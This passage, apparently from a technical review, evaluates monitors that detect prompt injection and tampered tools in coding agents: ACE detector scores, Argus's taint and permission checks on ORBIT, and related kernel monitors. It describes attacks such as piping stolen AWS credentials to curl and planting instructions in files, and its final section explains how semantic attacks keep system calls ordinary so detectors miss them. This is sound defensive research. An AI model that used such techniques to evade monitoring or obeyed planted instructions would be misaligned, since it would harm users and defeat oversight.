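On known attacks, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.922 with application evidence, 0.931 with kernel evidence and 0.988 with both. On held-out attack families, the scores fell to 0.703, 0.750 and 0.850. The table gives the mean AUROC on held-out families for all ten detectors.

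| Detector | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B, prompted | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
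| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

Every detector scored higher with kernel evidence than with application evidence, and all the kernel scores were well above the 0.572 that Falco's default rules reached. For XGBoost, the gap between kernel and application evidence is only about 0.05, which is small given that the standard error within a single attack family averages about 0.08. The standard errors are this large because many sessions repeat the same attack design or harmless setup, and King and colleagues count only 153 distinct groups of related sessions for this test.

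All ten detectors did better with both kinds of evidence than with application evidence alone, and the confidence intervals for these differences all exclude zero. Compared with using kernel evidence alone, adding application evidence clearly helped AdaBoost, XGBoost, TabPFN and Qwen3-80B, clearly hurt Llama, and had an uncertain effect on the other five. King and colleagues suggest that Llama learned details of the training transcripts that didn't carry over to new attacks, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

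The application-level record also lacks the user's opening request in about 29% of sessions. This doesn't seem to explain the weaker application scores, because all six language models still did better with kernel evidence when King and colleagues scored only the sessions with a recorded request.

The prompted models depended heavily on the attack descriptions and examples in their prompts. With neither, the three Qwen3 models scored between 0.502 and 0.520 on system-call and application-level evidence combined, which is close to guessing. The attack descriptions stayed in the prompt during the held-out test, so these models had some information about the attack family that was missing from their examples.

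### How much Llama relied on addresses and file names

Llama's score of 0.922 with kernel evidence is the highest in the held-out test. But unlike XGBoost, Llama could read the network addresses and the names of temporary files, so it could learn to recognise the reserved addresses that ACE's attacks use.

King and colleagues checked this by replacing the outside addresses and most names under `/tmp` in the summaries with placeholders, leaving all the counts unchanged. Llama's score fell to 0.620. After they retrained it on the masked summaries, it reached 0.759, about the same as XGBoost's 0.750.

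Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn of this kind of shortcut in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. Their example is a network intrusion detector that learns to recognise a range of IP addresses because many of the attacks in its data came from that range.

Masking also removes legitimate evidence, because an unfamiliar address is a reason for suspicion. A detector on a real machine could compare each address with the ones the user's agent normally contacts. But Llama was given no such history, so there is little reason to expect it to score 0.922 against an attacker who uses an ordinary rented server. The two fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models were given the same lists and probably benefited in the same way.

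If the names account for most of Llama's lead, fine-tuning may not be worth the computing time. Fine-tuning 108 versions of the three language models took 369 hours on graphics processors, while all the decision-tree and table-based detectors together needed less than five hours of processor time across both tests.

### From scores to alarms

King and colleagues also measured how many attacks four of the detectors caught at a fixed false positive rate. They used 1,871 sessions with MCP servers, including 731 in which an attack took effect. The detectors had been trained on every kind of attack in these sessions. For comparison, they ran Cisco's mcp-scanner, which searches tool descriptions for suspicious phrases before the agent starts.

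| Detector | Evidence | Attacks caught at default threshold | False positive rate at default threshold | Attacks caught at 1% false positives or fewer | Attacks caught at 5% or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Both | 92.2% | 3.8% | 86.2% | 93.6% |
| TabPFN | Both | 91.7% | 4.0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Kernel | 98.1% | 2.6% | 82.2% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, prompted | Both | 73.2% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
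| Cisco mcp-scanner | Tool descriptions | 15.9% | 16.3% | – | – |

The scanner did no better than flagging sessions at random. Many of the tampered servers have unchanged descriptions, and the hostile descriptions that King and colleagues wrote use different wording from the scanner's rules.

Qwen3-80B had a reasonable AUROC, but it gave the same confidence score to so many sessions that no threshold could keep most attacks while dropping enough false alarms.

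XGBoost looks much more usable. Suppose again that a company runs 10,000 sessions a day and attackers hijack 10 of them. At the strictest threshold in the table, where XGBoost's actual false positive rate was 0.88%, it would catch about 9 attacks and raise about 88 false alarms, so about 9% of its alarms would be real.

Even these results are optimistic, because King and colleagues chose the 1% and 5% thresholds using the same sessions on which they measured the results, whereas an operator would have to set a threshold in advance. They present the results only as a description of those sessions. The detectors would probably also catch far fewer new kinds of attack at the same false positive rate, since XGBoost's AUROC with both kinds of evidence dropped from 0.988 to 0.850 on held-out attack families.

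### Moving to a different agent

A detector may learn the habits of Claude Code instead of the signs of an attack. To test this, King and colleagues recorded 592 sessions with a different model, Mistral's Devstral 2, running in a small Python program they wrote. They took one detector from each of the four groups, trained or prompted it with ACE sessions from a single attack family, and tested it on the new agent's sessions from the same family. The test therefore doesn't show how the detectors handle new kinds of attack. The table gives the AUROC for each family.

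| Detector | Shell commands | Theft of secrets | Ordered file writes | Resource exhaustion | Log tampering | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, both | 0.941 | 0.718 | 0.995 | 0.806 | 0.750 | 0.842 |
| TabPFN, both | 0.487 | 0.418 | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.535 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-80B, both | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, kernel | 1.000 | 0.605 | 0.879 | 0.961 | 0.801 | 0.849 |

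TabPFN had the best score of any numeric detector on ACE's held-out attacks but did worst here. King and colleagues traced the failure mainly to one feature, the number of distinct paths under `/tmp`. Claude Code keeps temporary files there, so every ACE session had at least one such path. The new agent kept its tool results in memory, and 57% of its sessions had none. TabPFN had no examples of sessions without these paths, harmless or malicious, and its scores became unreliable.

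XGBoost used the same 86 features but was less affected. King and colleagues' explanation is that decision trees can ignore an unhelpful feature, whereas TabPFN bases each prediction on all the features together. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 methods on 142 datasets and found a similar weakness. Pretrained models such as TabPFN did well when new rows resembled the training data, but did worse than decision trees when the rows came from groups missing from that data, such as a new hospital. The comparison used a different version of TabPFN and no agent data, so it makes King and colleagues' explanation more likely but doesn't confirm it.

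The other detectors also scored below their averages on the theft of secrets, a goal of many attackers. XGBoost fell to 0.718 and Llama to 0.605. An operator who adopts a new agent would need to test an old detector on each kind of attack before relying on it.

Given only one harmless and one malicious example from each family, Qwen3-80B classified the new sessions almost perfectly. However, it scored only 0.835 on ACE, even for known attacks, which suggests that the new sessions were easier to classify. They contain 13 attack designs, and the harmless sessions come from just seven templates. A wider range of harmless work would probably include some that looks more like an attack.

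### Which attacks the system calls reveal

King and colleagues also broke down the results for known attacks by mechanic. The table gives the average AUROC across all ten detectors. It omits planted references in retrieved documents and manipulated preferences, the two mechanics on which kernel evidence gave an AUROC below 0.75.

| Mechanic | Application | Kernel | Both | Malicious sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
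| Silent logging of secrets | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 244 |
| Write ordered by planted text | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 162 |
| Resource exhaustion | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 | 109 |
| Log tampering | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 | 11 |
| Direct credential read | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 | 227 |
| Persistence | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.982 | 24 |
| Shell command after reading content | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 | 264 |
| Altered tool input formats | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 | 85 |
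| Network redirection | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 | 37 |
| Hostile tool descriptions | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 | 113 |

Kernel evidence did best on the silent logging of secrets, scoring 0.976. Application evidence scored only 0.586 on these attacks, because the transcript shows neither the credentials being read nor the log being written. This is a strong argument for recording system calls, but all of these attacks came from tampered tools, so the result doesn't show that a detector can recognise an agent misled by planted text. The same limitation applies to log tampering, where the score is also based on only 11 malicious sessions.

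The results for shell commands and credential reads are more relevant to prompt injection, because some of those attacks arrived through planted files and memory notes. Kernel evidence scored 0.846 on shell commands and 0.882 on credential reads. Application evidence scored 0.876 on credential reads, and combining the two raised that score to 0.978. The combination may work better because the transcript shows what the agent asked for, while the system calls show what the programs did.

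Even so, neither figure measures prompt injection detection alone, because both groups also include tampered tools and malicious user requests. King and colleagues don't report a separate score for each route, so a detector could do well on the whole group and still miss many of the sessions in which an injected instruction misled the agent.

For hostile tool descriptions, which manipulate the context, kernel evidence scored 0.756, barely above the 0.75 threshold for acceptable discrimination. A description shows up in the system calls only if it changes what the agent does next, for example by leading it to use an extra tool. Application evidence scored 0.783. Combining the two raised the average to 0.902, so the combination helps most where each kind of evidence gives only a weak indication.

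### What counts as a malicious session

All these scores depend on how King and colleagues labelled the sessions. They counted a session as malicious only if they had set up an attack and its effect appeared in the recorded evidence. The table groups all 4,047 sessions by what happened in them.

| What happened | Sessions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No attack set up | 1,225 | Harmless |
| Attack took effect | 1,358 | Malicious |
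| Agent never used the poisoned tool or material | 1,002 | Harmless |
| Agent used it, but the attack was of a kind that leaves no signature | 66 | Harmless |
| Agent used it, but the expected effect did not appear | 396 | Left out |

Nearly half of the sessions labelled harmless therefore contained an attack that never ran. This labelling makes sense for detecting damage, because a tampered tool that never runs does none. It makes less sense for detecting context poisoning, because a hostile tool description can already be in the context of a session labelled harmless. If a detector flagged such a session, King and colleagues would count it as a false alarm.

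The test for whether an attack had an effect can also be lenient. For some designs, it only checks whether a tool description contains the poisoned phrase, which doesn't show that the agent obeyed it.

Arp and colleagues advise against removing cases with uncertain labels from a test, because a detector in use will face such cases too. King and colleagues removed 396 of them but checked how much this mattered by rescoring seven trained detectors. They first added most of the omitted sessions to the malicious group, and then added the sessions in which the agent never used the poisoned material. The table gives the results for held-out families.

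| Detector and evidence | Attack took effect | Also used without the expected effect | Also never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, application | 0.703 | 0.686 | 0.536 |
| XGBoost, kernel | 0.750 | 0.730 | 0.580 |
| XGBoost, both | 0.850 | 0.830 | 0.709 |
| TabPFN, both | 0.874 | 0.832 | 0.751 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, kernel | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.752 |

Adding the omitted sessions made little difference, but adding the unused attacks lowered the scores of all seven detectors on all three kinds of evidence, by 0.081 to 0.179. XGBoost with kernel evidence fell to 0.580, not much better than chance. A poisoned tool that the agent never uses adds no calls of its own to the trace, so a kernel-based detector has little to detect.

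The detectors were also trained on data that labelled unused attacks as harmless, which explains some of the fall. A detector trained to find poisoned material might do better, at least with application evidence. The last column doesn't measure context poisoning exactly either, because it includes planted files that the agent may never have opened and tampered code that puts no text into the context.

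### The simulated network and the timing of an alarm

For safety, King and colleagues sent all the agent's outside traffic to a local system that intercepted it. When an attack tried to send data to a reserved address, the connection succeeded and the trace recorded the number of bytes sent. On a real network, a firewall might block the upload, the program might try again, or the attacker's server might send back more commands. Each of these would change the number of connections and sends, and King and colleagues acknowledge that these features would look different in real use. This could make attacks easier or harder to detect, and ACE can't show which.

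The detectors also work only after a session has ended, because their features are totals for the whole session. A user alerted then could replace stolen keys but couldn't prevent the theft. A detector could calculate the same totals during a session, but its scores on partial sessions might be quite different from its scores on full ones.

Other designs, such as Agent-Sentry, decide on each action before it runs. Sequeira and colleagues describe a version in which XGBoost estimates the probability that a proposed tool call is malicious. One feature checks whether a value that supposedly came from the user appears in an untrusted email instead.

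Fixed rules don't need totals either, because a single forbidden call can trigger them. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents in virtual machines and applied rules to their system calls, such as a ban on reading private keys. They tested the rules on skills containing malicious instructions, which enter the agent's context when it loads the skill. Without training, the rules detected four of five attack categories and raised no false alarms in 50 runs.

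This result is much better than that of Falco's default rules on ACE, and the attacks are closer to context poisoning than ACE's tampered tools are. Bühler and colleagues applied their rules to recordings after each run, but a monitor could in principle apply them as each call happens. The test was small, however, and zero false alarms in 50 independent runs would be compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 6%.

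## Checking each operation against the user's request

A monitor can also check an agent's operations against what the user asked for. It works out which files and servers the task involves, permits the operations that the task calls for, and treats other risky operations as deviations. Unlike a baseline, this approach doesn't need recordings of normal work, and it doesn't need the recordings of attacks that most trained classifiers also require. It can therefore be used with a new agent or an unfamiliar task, provided the request is detailed enough to show what the task needs.

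The permissions have to come from trusted text, or a planted instruction could add to them. For this reason, the system for tool calls described in *TraceGrant* (2026) lists the permitted effects before the agent reads anything from the network. Kashyap and colleagues apply the same principle to system calls in Argus.

A deviation from the user's request, like a deviation from a baseline, doesn't prove an injection, because agents also make their own reasoning errors, as *When Actions Go Off-Task* notes.

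### Turning the request into permissions

Argus first has to identify the user's request. It copies the agent's messages to the model before they are encrypted, but some agent software labels tool results as user messages, so Argus can't rely on that label alone. It accepts a passage as the user's only if the same text arrived through the command line, the terminal or a local connection that the operator set up for user input. Text planted in a web page that the agent fetches doesn't arrive that way, so it can't become part of the request. If the user pastes the attacker's text into the terminal, however, Argus treats it as the user's own.

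A language model then reads only the accepted text and lists each file and server the user names, along with what the user wants done with it. The agent may read any named file, but it may modify the file only if the user asks for a change, and delete it only if the user asks to remove, move or replace it. The agent may also send data to any named server.

The model must quote the words in the user's request that justify each right to modify or delete. Argus discards the right unless the quoted words and the target's name both appear in the request, so the agent gains no access to a file that the model invented.

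Few requests name everything a task needs, so Argus also lets the agent read and modify anything in its working folder, and delete files it created there. The operator can also allow servers that many tasks use, such as the Python package index, and folders for temporary files.

Some legitimate targets appear only in data that the agent finds along the way, such as the account number on a bill. Progent's automatic version has a language model write rules from the user's request. *NOMOS* (2026) describes four payment tasks in which those rules couldn't specify the recipient, so they let through a payment to the attacker's account. NOMOS takes its rules from a written policy instead. The policy allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in past transactions, and NOMOS refused all 37 attempts to pay the attacker. *TraceGrant* proposes specifying in advance what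 kind of record a value like the account number must come from.

Argus has no equivalent rule for targets that the request doesn't name. It leaves the risky ones to a second language model.

### How Argus judges an operation

Argus holds operations that could affect something outside the agent's own work: sending data, changing files outside the permitted folders, deleting or replacing files that existed before the session, and signalling processes outside the agent's process tree. It lets file reads, program starts and writes in the working folder go ahead and examines them afterwards.

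Most operations need only a quick check in the kernel, which looks up the target in a table of permissions. The table identifies a file by its inode, the kernel's own record of the file, so an attacker can't get around the check by renaming the file or creating a link to it. If the table contains no matching permission, Argus tries three further checks in order:

1. It compares the path exactly as the program gave it with the file names in the request.
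2. It works out which file the path really leads to and looks again. If the user named `~/docs/report.txt` and a program working in `~/proj` opens `../docs/report.txt`, the two strings differ but refer to the same file.
3. It asks a second language model whether the operation fits the request.

An operation matches the request only if the request covers both the target and the type of access. If the user asks for a summary of `report.txt` and the agent tries to delete it, the path matches but the request permits only reading, so the deletion goes to the second model.

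That model receives a record of the request, the permissions, the operation, the chain of programs that led to it, and any sensitive files involved. It returns a verdict, a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1. Argus allows the operation only if the model judges it consistent with the request with a confidence of at least 0.7. In Kashyap and colleagues' example, the model rejects the deletion of `report.txt` with a confidence of 0.95. The confidence is the model's own estimate, so verdicts with a score of 0.7 may not be right 70% of the time. Kashyap and colleagues don't report how a different threshold would change their results.

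Like Agent-Sentry's intent check, this model doesn't receive retrieved content, but the attacker's words can still reach it through a file path or a command's arguments. It is therefore prompted to treat any instruction in the record as a sign of injection.

### Argus and the stolen credentials

In the failing-test example, the user's request is to fix the failing test in `~/proj`. It names no other file and no server. Argus handles the six steps of the trace as follows:

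| Step | What Argus finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Python opens the test file | The file is not sensitive | Allowed |
| Python writes to a source file | The file is in `~/proj` | Allowed |
| pip connects to PyPI | The server is on the operator's list | Allowed |
| cat opens the AWS credentials | The file is on a list of sensitive files | Allowed, but cat is now tainted |
| cat sends its output to curl | The data comes from a tainted process | curl is now tainted |
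| curl connects to an outside server | Neither the request nor the operator's list includes it, and the second model judges the upload inconsistent with the request | Held, then stopped |

Taint is a mark on a process or file that has touched sensitive data. Argus taints any process that opens a file from a list of credential and key stores. If a tainted process writes to a file, the file becomes tainted, and so does any process that later reads it. Argus would still connect the upload to the credentials if the attacker first saved them in an archive and then uploaded the archive with a separate command.

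Argus lets cat read the credentials because the read alone doesn't send them anywhere. When curl tries to connect, Argus kills only curl and any processes curl has started. The agent's command fails, but the agent can go on repairing the test. By default, Argus ends the session after ten such interventions, which limits how often an injected instruction can make the agent try again.

### Why taint spreads to the whole agent

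Suppose the agent is investigating a login error and runs `cat ~/.aws/credentials` without sending the output to curl. The output returns to the agent's process through a pipe, which taints the agent. Every process it starts for the rest of the session inherits the taint.

This approach is cautious because the secret is now in the model's context, and the model could copy it into any later command. Argus can't detect from the system calls whether the model has done so.

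Argus lets an untainted process connect to any server on the operator's list. A tainted process can connect freely only to servers named in the request, and it needs the second model's approval for the others on the list. If the agent now runs pip to install a missing package, pip has to wait for the second model to decide whether it can connect to PyPI. Before the agent read the credentials, pip could have connected immediately.

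The agent's next message to its model provider should need approval too, since users rarely name the provider in a request and Kashyap and colleagues describe no exception. If the second model refused the message, the agent couldn't continue.

Once the agent is tainted, the taint no longer distinguishes a command that contains the secret from one that doesn't. Argus then depends more on the second model, and each extra decision is another chance for a false alarm or a missed theft. Servers named in the request are also exempt, so if one of them hosts a site where anyone can post, a tainted process can send the secret there without further checks.

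### Holding an operation until there is a verdict

An alarm raised after an upload can't undo it. Tetragon is a Linux security tool, and its *Enforcement* documentation describes two ways to intervene from the kernel. Tetragon can return an error to the program so the requested function never runs, or send the process a signal, for example to kill it.

Returning an error works well for a fixed rule, but the kernel program has to decide immediately and can't call a language model. Argus solves this by cancelling the system call before it takes effect and pausing the whole process while software outside the kernel obtains a verdict. If the operation is acceptable, that software records a permission and resumes the process, and the kernel makes the same call again. Argus kills the process if the operation is unacceptable or no verdict arrives in time.

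*AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that also suspends processes but handles delays in the opposite way. If its checks on a process take longer than a set limit (110 seconds in the paper's tests), the monitor stops holding that process's operations and only logs them. This keeps slow tools working, but an attack that comes after many harmless operations could get through.

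A monitor also has to check each attempt to send data, as well as each new connection, because a program could connect to a server, then read a secret and send it over the open connection. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel monitor that checks both, and Argus also checks both.

Attaching Argus to an agent takes about 21 milliseconds. Kashyap and colleagues don't report how long held operations waited for a verdict or how many needed the second model, so the overhead during a session is unclear.

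### Argus's results on ORBIT

Kashyap and colleagues built ORBIT on AgentDojo, replacing the benchmark's simulated tools with real shell commands. ORBIT has 126 attack scenarios in nine groups. Eight of the groups combine each of five user tasks with each of three hostile texts, and the ninth has six scenarios. The 43 harmless scenarios are the same user tasks without the hostile text.

Each successful attack leaves a distinctive trace, such as a particular file or network event. A scoring program checks for that trace after the run and ignores Argus's alerts, so an alert saying an attack was stopped can't improve Argus's score. An attack that succeeds before Argus reacts still counts as successful.

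| Agent's model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Argus lowered attack success for every model, but the improvement for GPT-5.1 is slightly overstated. In Kashyap and colleagues' results for each group, GPT-5.1's attack success rate with Argus includes 15 scenarios in which the planted text targets the monitor, while its rate without Argus leaves them out. On the 111 scenarios included in both rates, its rate with Argus would be 44.1%.

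Argus reduced the number of successful credential theft attacks on GPT-5.1 from 15 out of 15 to 4. GPT-5.1 is the only substantial test for this type of attack, because the other models resisted nearly all of the attacks without Argus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 15, and the other two models fell for only one or two. Argus also stopped all 15 attacks that tried to make GPT-5.1 run the attacker's commands.

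With Argus running, 49 attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded. In 14 of them, the hostile instruction was in the user's own task, which Argus trusts by design, so those 14 are weak evidence of how well it detects planted text. Of the other 35, 28 came through files, search results or web pages.

In six scenarios, an attacker probes Argus's authorisation rules. Argus reduced the attacker's success in these scenarios only for Claude Opus 4.7. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that the overall rates may overstate how well Argus works against an attacker who knows its design. No attack on the monitor itself disabled Argus, and AgentSentinel withstood 17 of 20 such attacks in its own tests.

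The false positive rate depends heavily on the agent's model. With GLM-5.2, Argus raised a false alarm in 12 of the 43 harmless scenarios, including all five that involved web content. Argus had the same settings with every model, so the models must have carried out the same tasks differently. Kashyap and colleagues attribute most of these alarms to addresses that the agent found during the task, which the user couldn't have named in the request. At GLM-5.2's rate, a company running 10,000 harmless sessions a day would get about 2,800 false alarms.

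A false alarm may do little harm if the agent can find another way to finish its task. With Argus running, agents completed between 96.8% and 98.4% of their users' tasks, on average 0.7 percentage points less than without it. But these figures come from the attack scenarios, so they don't measure how often a false alarm stopped an agent from completing a harmless task.

### Comparison with other defences

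Kashyap and colleagues tested five defences on GPT-5.1, the model that followed injected instructions most often.

| Defence | Attack success | False positive rate | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | – | 98.4% |
| Delimiters | 97.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Instruction Prevention | 96.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| DataSentinel | 77.8% | 20.9% | 100.0% |
| CaMeL | 45.2% | 4.7% | 77.0% |
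| Argus | 38.9% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

Two of the defences only change the prompt, and neither made much difference. Delimiters puts tags around tool results and adds a warning not to trust the tagged text. Instruction Prevention adds a rule that the model should ignore any instructions in tool results.

DataSentinel uses a separate model to screen each document before the agent reads it. It stopped some attacks but raised false alarms in 9 of the 43 harmless scenarios. It screens documents without any information about the user's task or what the agent will do after reading them.

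CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task, stopped almost as many attacks as Argus. Argus stopped only eight more of the 126, a small difference for a test of this size. Its clearer advantage is that the agent completed far more of its users' tasks with Argus than with CaMeL.

CaMeL's results also vary a lot between tests. In Sequeira and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, it stopped every attack but completed only 37.1% of tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that ORBIT's agent does everything through shell commands, which are hard to control at the level of tool calls. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes a related difficulty with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. They normally look again before every action, which conflicts with making a plan before seeing any untrusted content. The paper proposes planning the whole task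 in advance, since software interfaces follow predictable steps.

### Models that refuse by themselves

Argus has a 100% defence rate with Claude Opus 4.7, but this rate includes attacks that the model itself refused. The model resisted 91.9% of the attacks without Argus, so Argus added 8.1 percentage points, or 9 of the 111 scenarios.

Newer models are harder to hijack. The Decoder reported that in a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

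If a model already resists nearly every attack, Argus can prevent few more, and its false alarms still interrupt harmless work. Argus is easier to justify for models that resist fewer attacks, or where a single theft would do great damage. It also covers attacks that don't depend on deceiving the model, such as a tampered local tool that sends credentials to an unknown server.

### Who sets the policy

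Argus derives most of its policy from the request. Three other kernel-based systems leave more of the decision to someone else.

| System | Who sets the policy | Operations that the policy doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Argus | The user, through the request, with additions from the operator | A second model judges the risky ones |
| AgentSentinel | The developer or operator, through preset rules | A second model judges the sensitive ones |
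| ActPlane | The agent, within rules loaded before it starts | Allowed |
| ContractWarden | A person, for each listed file or folder | Allowed |

When no preset rule settles a case, AgentSentinel uses a second model to judge it from a summary of the agent's messages and a record of recent system activity. Argus gives its second model the user's request instead of a summary of the conversation, so planted text has less chance to influence the verdict.

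Hu and colleagues tested AgentSentinel on 60 attack scenarios, some using planted text and others using backdoors or malicious programs. It defended successfully in 79.6% of cases on average, with rates from 61.7% with GPT-4 Turbo to 96.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they gave the second model only the messages and tool calls, without the system activity, the average fell to 29.2%. This is good evidence that system calls help such a model recognise attacks.

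The test is less informative about false alarms. All 60 scenarios contain an attack, so there is no false positive rate for harmless sessions. Hu and colleagues report an "FPR" of 10.8%, which they define as the share of tasks in which AgentSentinel accepted a malicious operation. But in their discussion they treat it as the share in which AgentSentinel refused a harmless one, often the installation of a software package.

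In ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues let the agent write its own rules because it knows the project best. A monitor can't enforce an instruction such as "run the tests before committing" until someone works out which command runs the tests. The agent can turn that instruction into a rule that blocks a commit unless the tests have passed since the last code change.

A hijacked agent could write weak rules or none, so ActPlane lets an operator load rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add to these but not weaken them. Some rules block an operation before it happens, while others kill the process afterwards, which may be too late to prevent the first harmful effect. ActPlane can also tell the agent which rule it broke. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the agent then complied after 97.7% of detected violations when it received an explanation, and after 31.4% when it received an error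 without one.

In another test, ActPlane enforced rules that a language model had written from the task description before the agent started. Of 361 tasks, 106 ended unsafely without ActPlane, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. But the tasks themselves call for something unsafe, such as leaking credentials, so the results concern harmful requests more than planted text.

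In **ContractWarden** (Cui et al.), a language model can suggest one of three settings for each listed file or folder, but a person has to confirm every choice. "Allow" adds no restriction, "deny" prevents access, and "no_egress" lets a process read the file but then bars it from sending anything over the network. In the failing-test example, "deny" would stop cat from opening the credentials, and "no_egress" would let cat read them but stop curl from connecting.

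The "no_egress" setting spreads the way taint does in Argus, but the consequences are harsher because ContractWarden has no list of exempt servers and no way to lift the restriction during a task. If the agent itself runs under the contract and reads the output of cat, it can no longer contact a model on another company's server, so it has to stop.

ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests, including one that checked whether the restriction followed data through a pipe. These tests show that the kernel enforces the chosen settings, but they involved no live agents, so they did not measure an attack success rate or a false positive rate. In workloads that did little except open and read files, ContractWarden added about 12% to the running time on a virtual machine and between 36% and 62% on a physical one. Agents would probably slow down much less, as they did under ActPlane.

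The protection also depends on the person's choices. ContractWarden doesn't protect a file that nobody listed, and someone who must confirm settings for every task may start approving them without much thought. Cui and colleagues say measuring this will require user studies.

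## Attacks that system calls do not reveal

Argus and similar monitors stop operations that don't fit the user's request. They help much less when the agent does the kind of thing the user asked for, but an attacker has influenced the content. In a semantic attack, the harm lies in the meaning or content of an action, while its system calls look ordinary. If an attack doesn't change the system calls at all, no detector that reads only system calls can find it. Many attacks change them slightly, and the amount of change sets an exact limit on how well such a detector can perform.

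### The limit on detection

Suppose that every session of a certain agent leaves one of three kinds of trace:

| Kind of trace | Harmless sessions | Attacked sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reads files and answers | 60% | 50% |
| Also edits a file | 30% | 20% |
| Also contacts a new server | 10% | 30% |

The total variation distance between the two groups, *d*, is the largest difference between them in the probability of any set of traces. Here, 30% of attacked sessions and 10% of harmless ones contact a new server. No other set of traces has a larger gap, so *d* is 0.2. A value of 0 would mean that every trace is equally likely in both groups, and 1 would mean that no trace occurs in both.

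At any threshold, a detector that reads only traces flags some set of them. Its detection rate is the probability that an attacked session's trace is in that set, and its false positive rate is the same probability for a harmless session. By the definition of *d*, the detection rate can't exceed the false positive rate by more than *d*:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + *d*

*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), which is about detecting AI-generated images, derives the same inequality from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics.

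The limit on AUROC follows. AUROC equals the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The highest possible curve starts at a detection rate of *d*, rises in a straight line to 1 where the false positive rate is 1 − *d*, and then stays at 1. The sloping part has a width of 1 − *d* and an average height of (1 + *d*)/2. The flat part has a width of *d* and a height of 1. Adding the two areas gives

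AUROC ≤ (1 − *d*)(1 + *d*)/2 + *d* = 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2

With *d* = 0.2, the bound is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proved this bound for detectors of AI-written text, and *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) used it for images. The same mathematics applies to system calls. Even the best detector may not reach the bound, and in the three-trace example it gets only 0.615.

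A detector with this limit would help little where attacks are rare. Suppose again that a company runs 10,000 sessions a day, attackers hijack 10 of them, and the company can tolerate about 9 false alarms. With *d* = 0.2, a detector could catch 2 of the 10 attacks on average, so most of its alarms would be false. An AUROC of 0.9 would require a *d* of at least 0.55.

The attacker can also lower *d* by choosing actions that use the same programs, files and servers as the user's task.

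However, this limit applies only to judging a single session. Small differences add up over many sessions, as *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows for samples of text. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), reliable detection takes on the order of 1/*d*² independent samples. In the example, an operator could count how many of 50 sessions contacted a new server. Raising an alarm at ten or more would catch 96% of batches in which every session was attacked, with a false positive rate of about 2.5%. This could expose a tampered tool that misbehaves every time the agent uses it, but it wouldn't help detect a single theft. If *d* is 0, extra sessions don't help.

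The limit also depends on what the detector reads. Two sessions with the same trace may have different transcripts, so a detector that reads the transcript as well as the trace may have a higher limit. Reducing a trace to a few counts can lower the limit but cannot raise it. None of the tests of agent monitors described so far measured *d*, so a low score may mean that the traces are alike or just that the detector is poor.

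### How an attack can keep its system calls ordinary

The simplest semantic attack changes only the agent's answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to read ten reviews and recommend a backup service, and one review contains a hidden instruction to favour a particular company. The agent still fetches the same ten pages and prints a recommendation. The attack may change the recommendation's length by a few bytes, but honest recommendations also vary by that much.

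An attacker can also put harmful content in a file that the user asked the agent to edit. In the failing-test example, a planted comment might tell the agent to make the test pass by removing a password check from `src/app.py`. The agent opens and writes to that file, as the user expected. The trace may include some of the new code, but a monitor would have to analyse what the code does to detect the harm, which is code review rather than a search for unusual system calls.

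Data theft can look ordinary if the data goes to a permitted destination. Suppose the user asks the agent to describe a bug on a public issue tracker, and planted text tells it to include customers' names from the project's log file. The agent has good reason to read the log and to contact the tracker. A large upload might stand out by its size, but a few names would not. Taint tracking helps only if someone has listed the log as sensitive.

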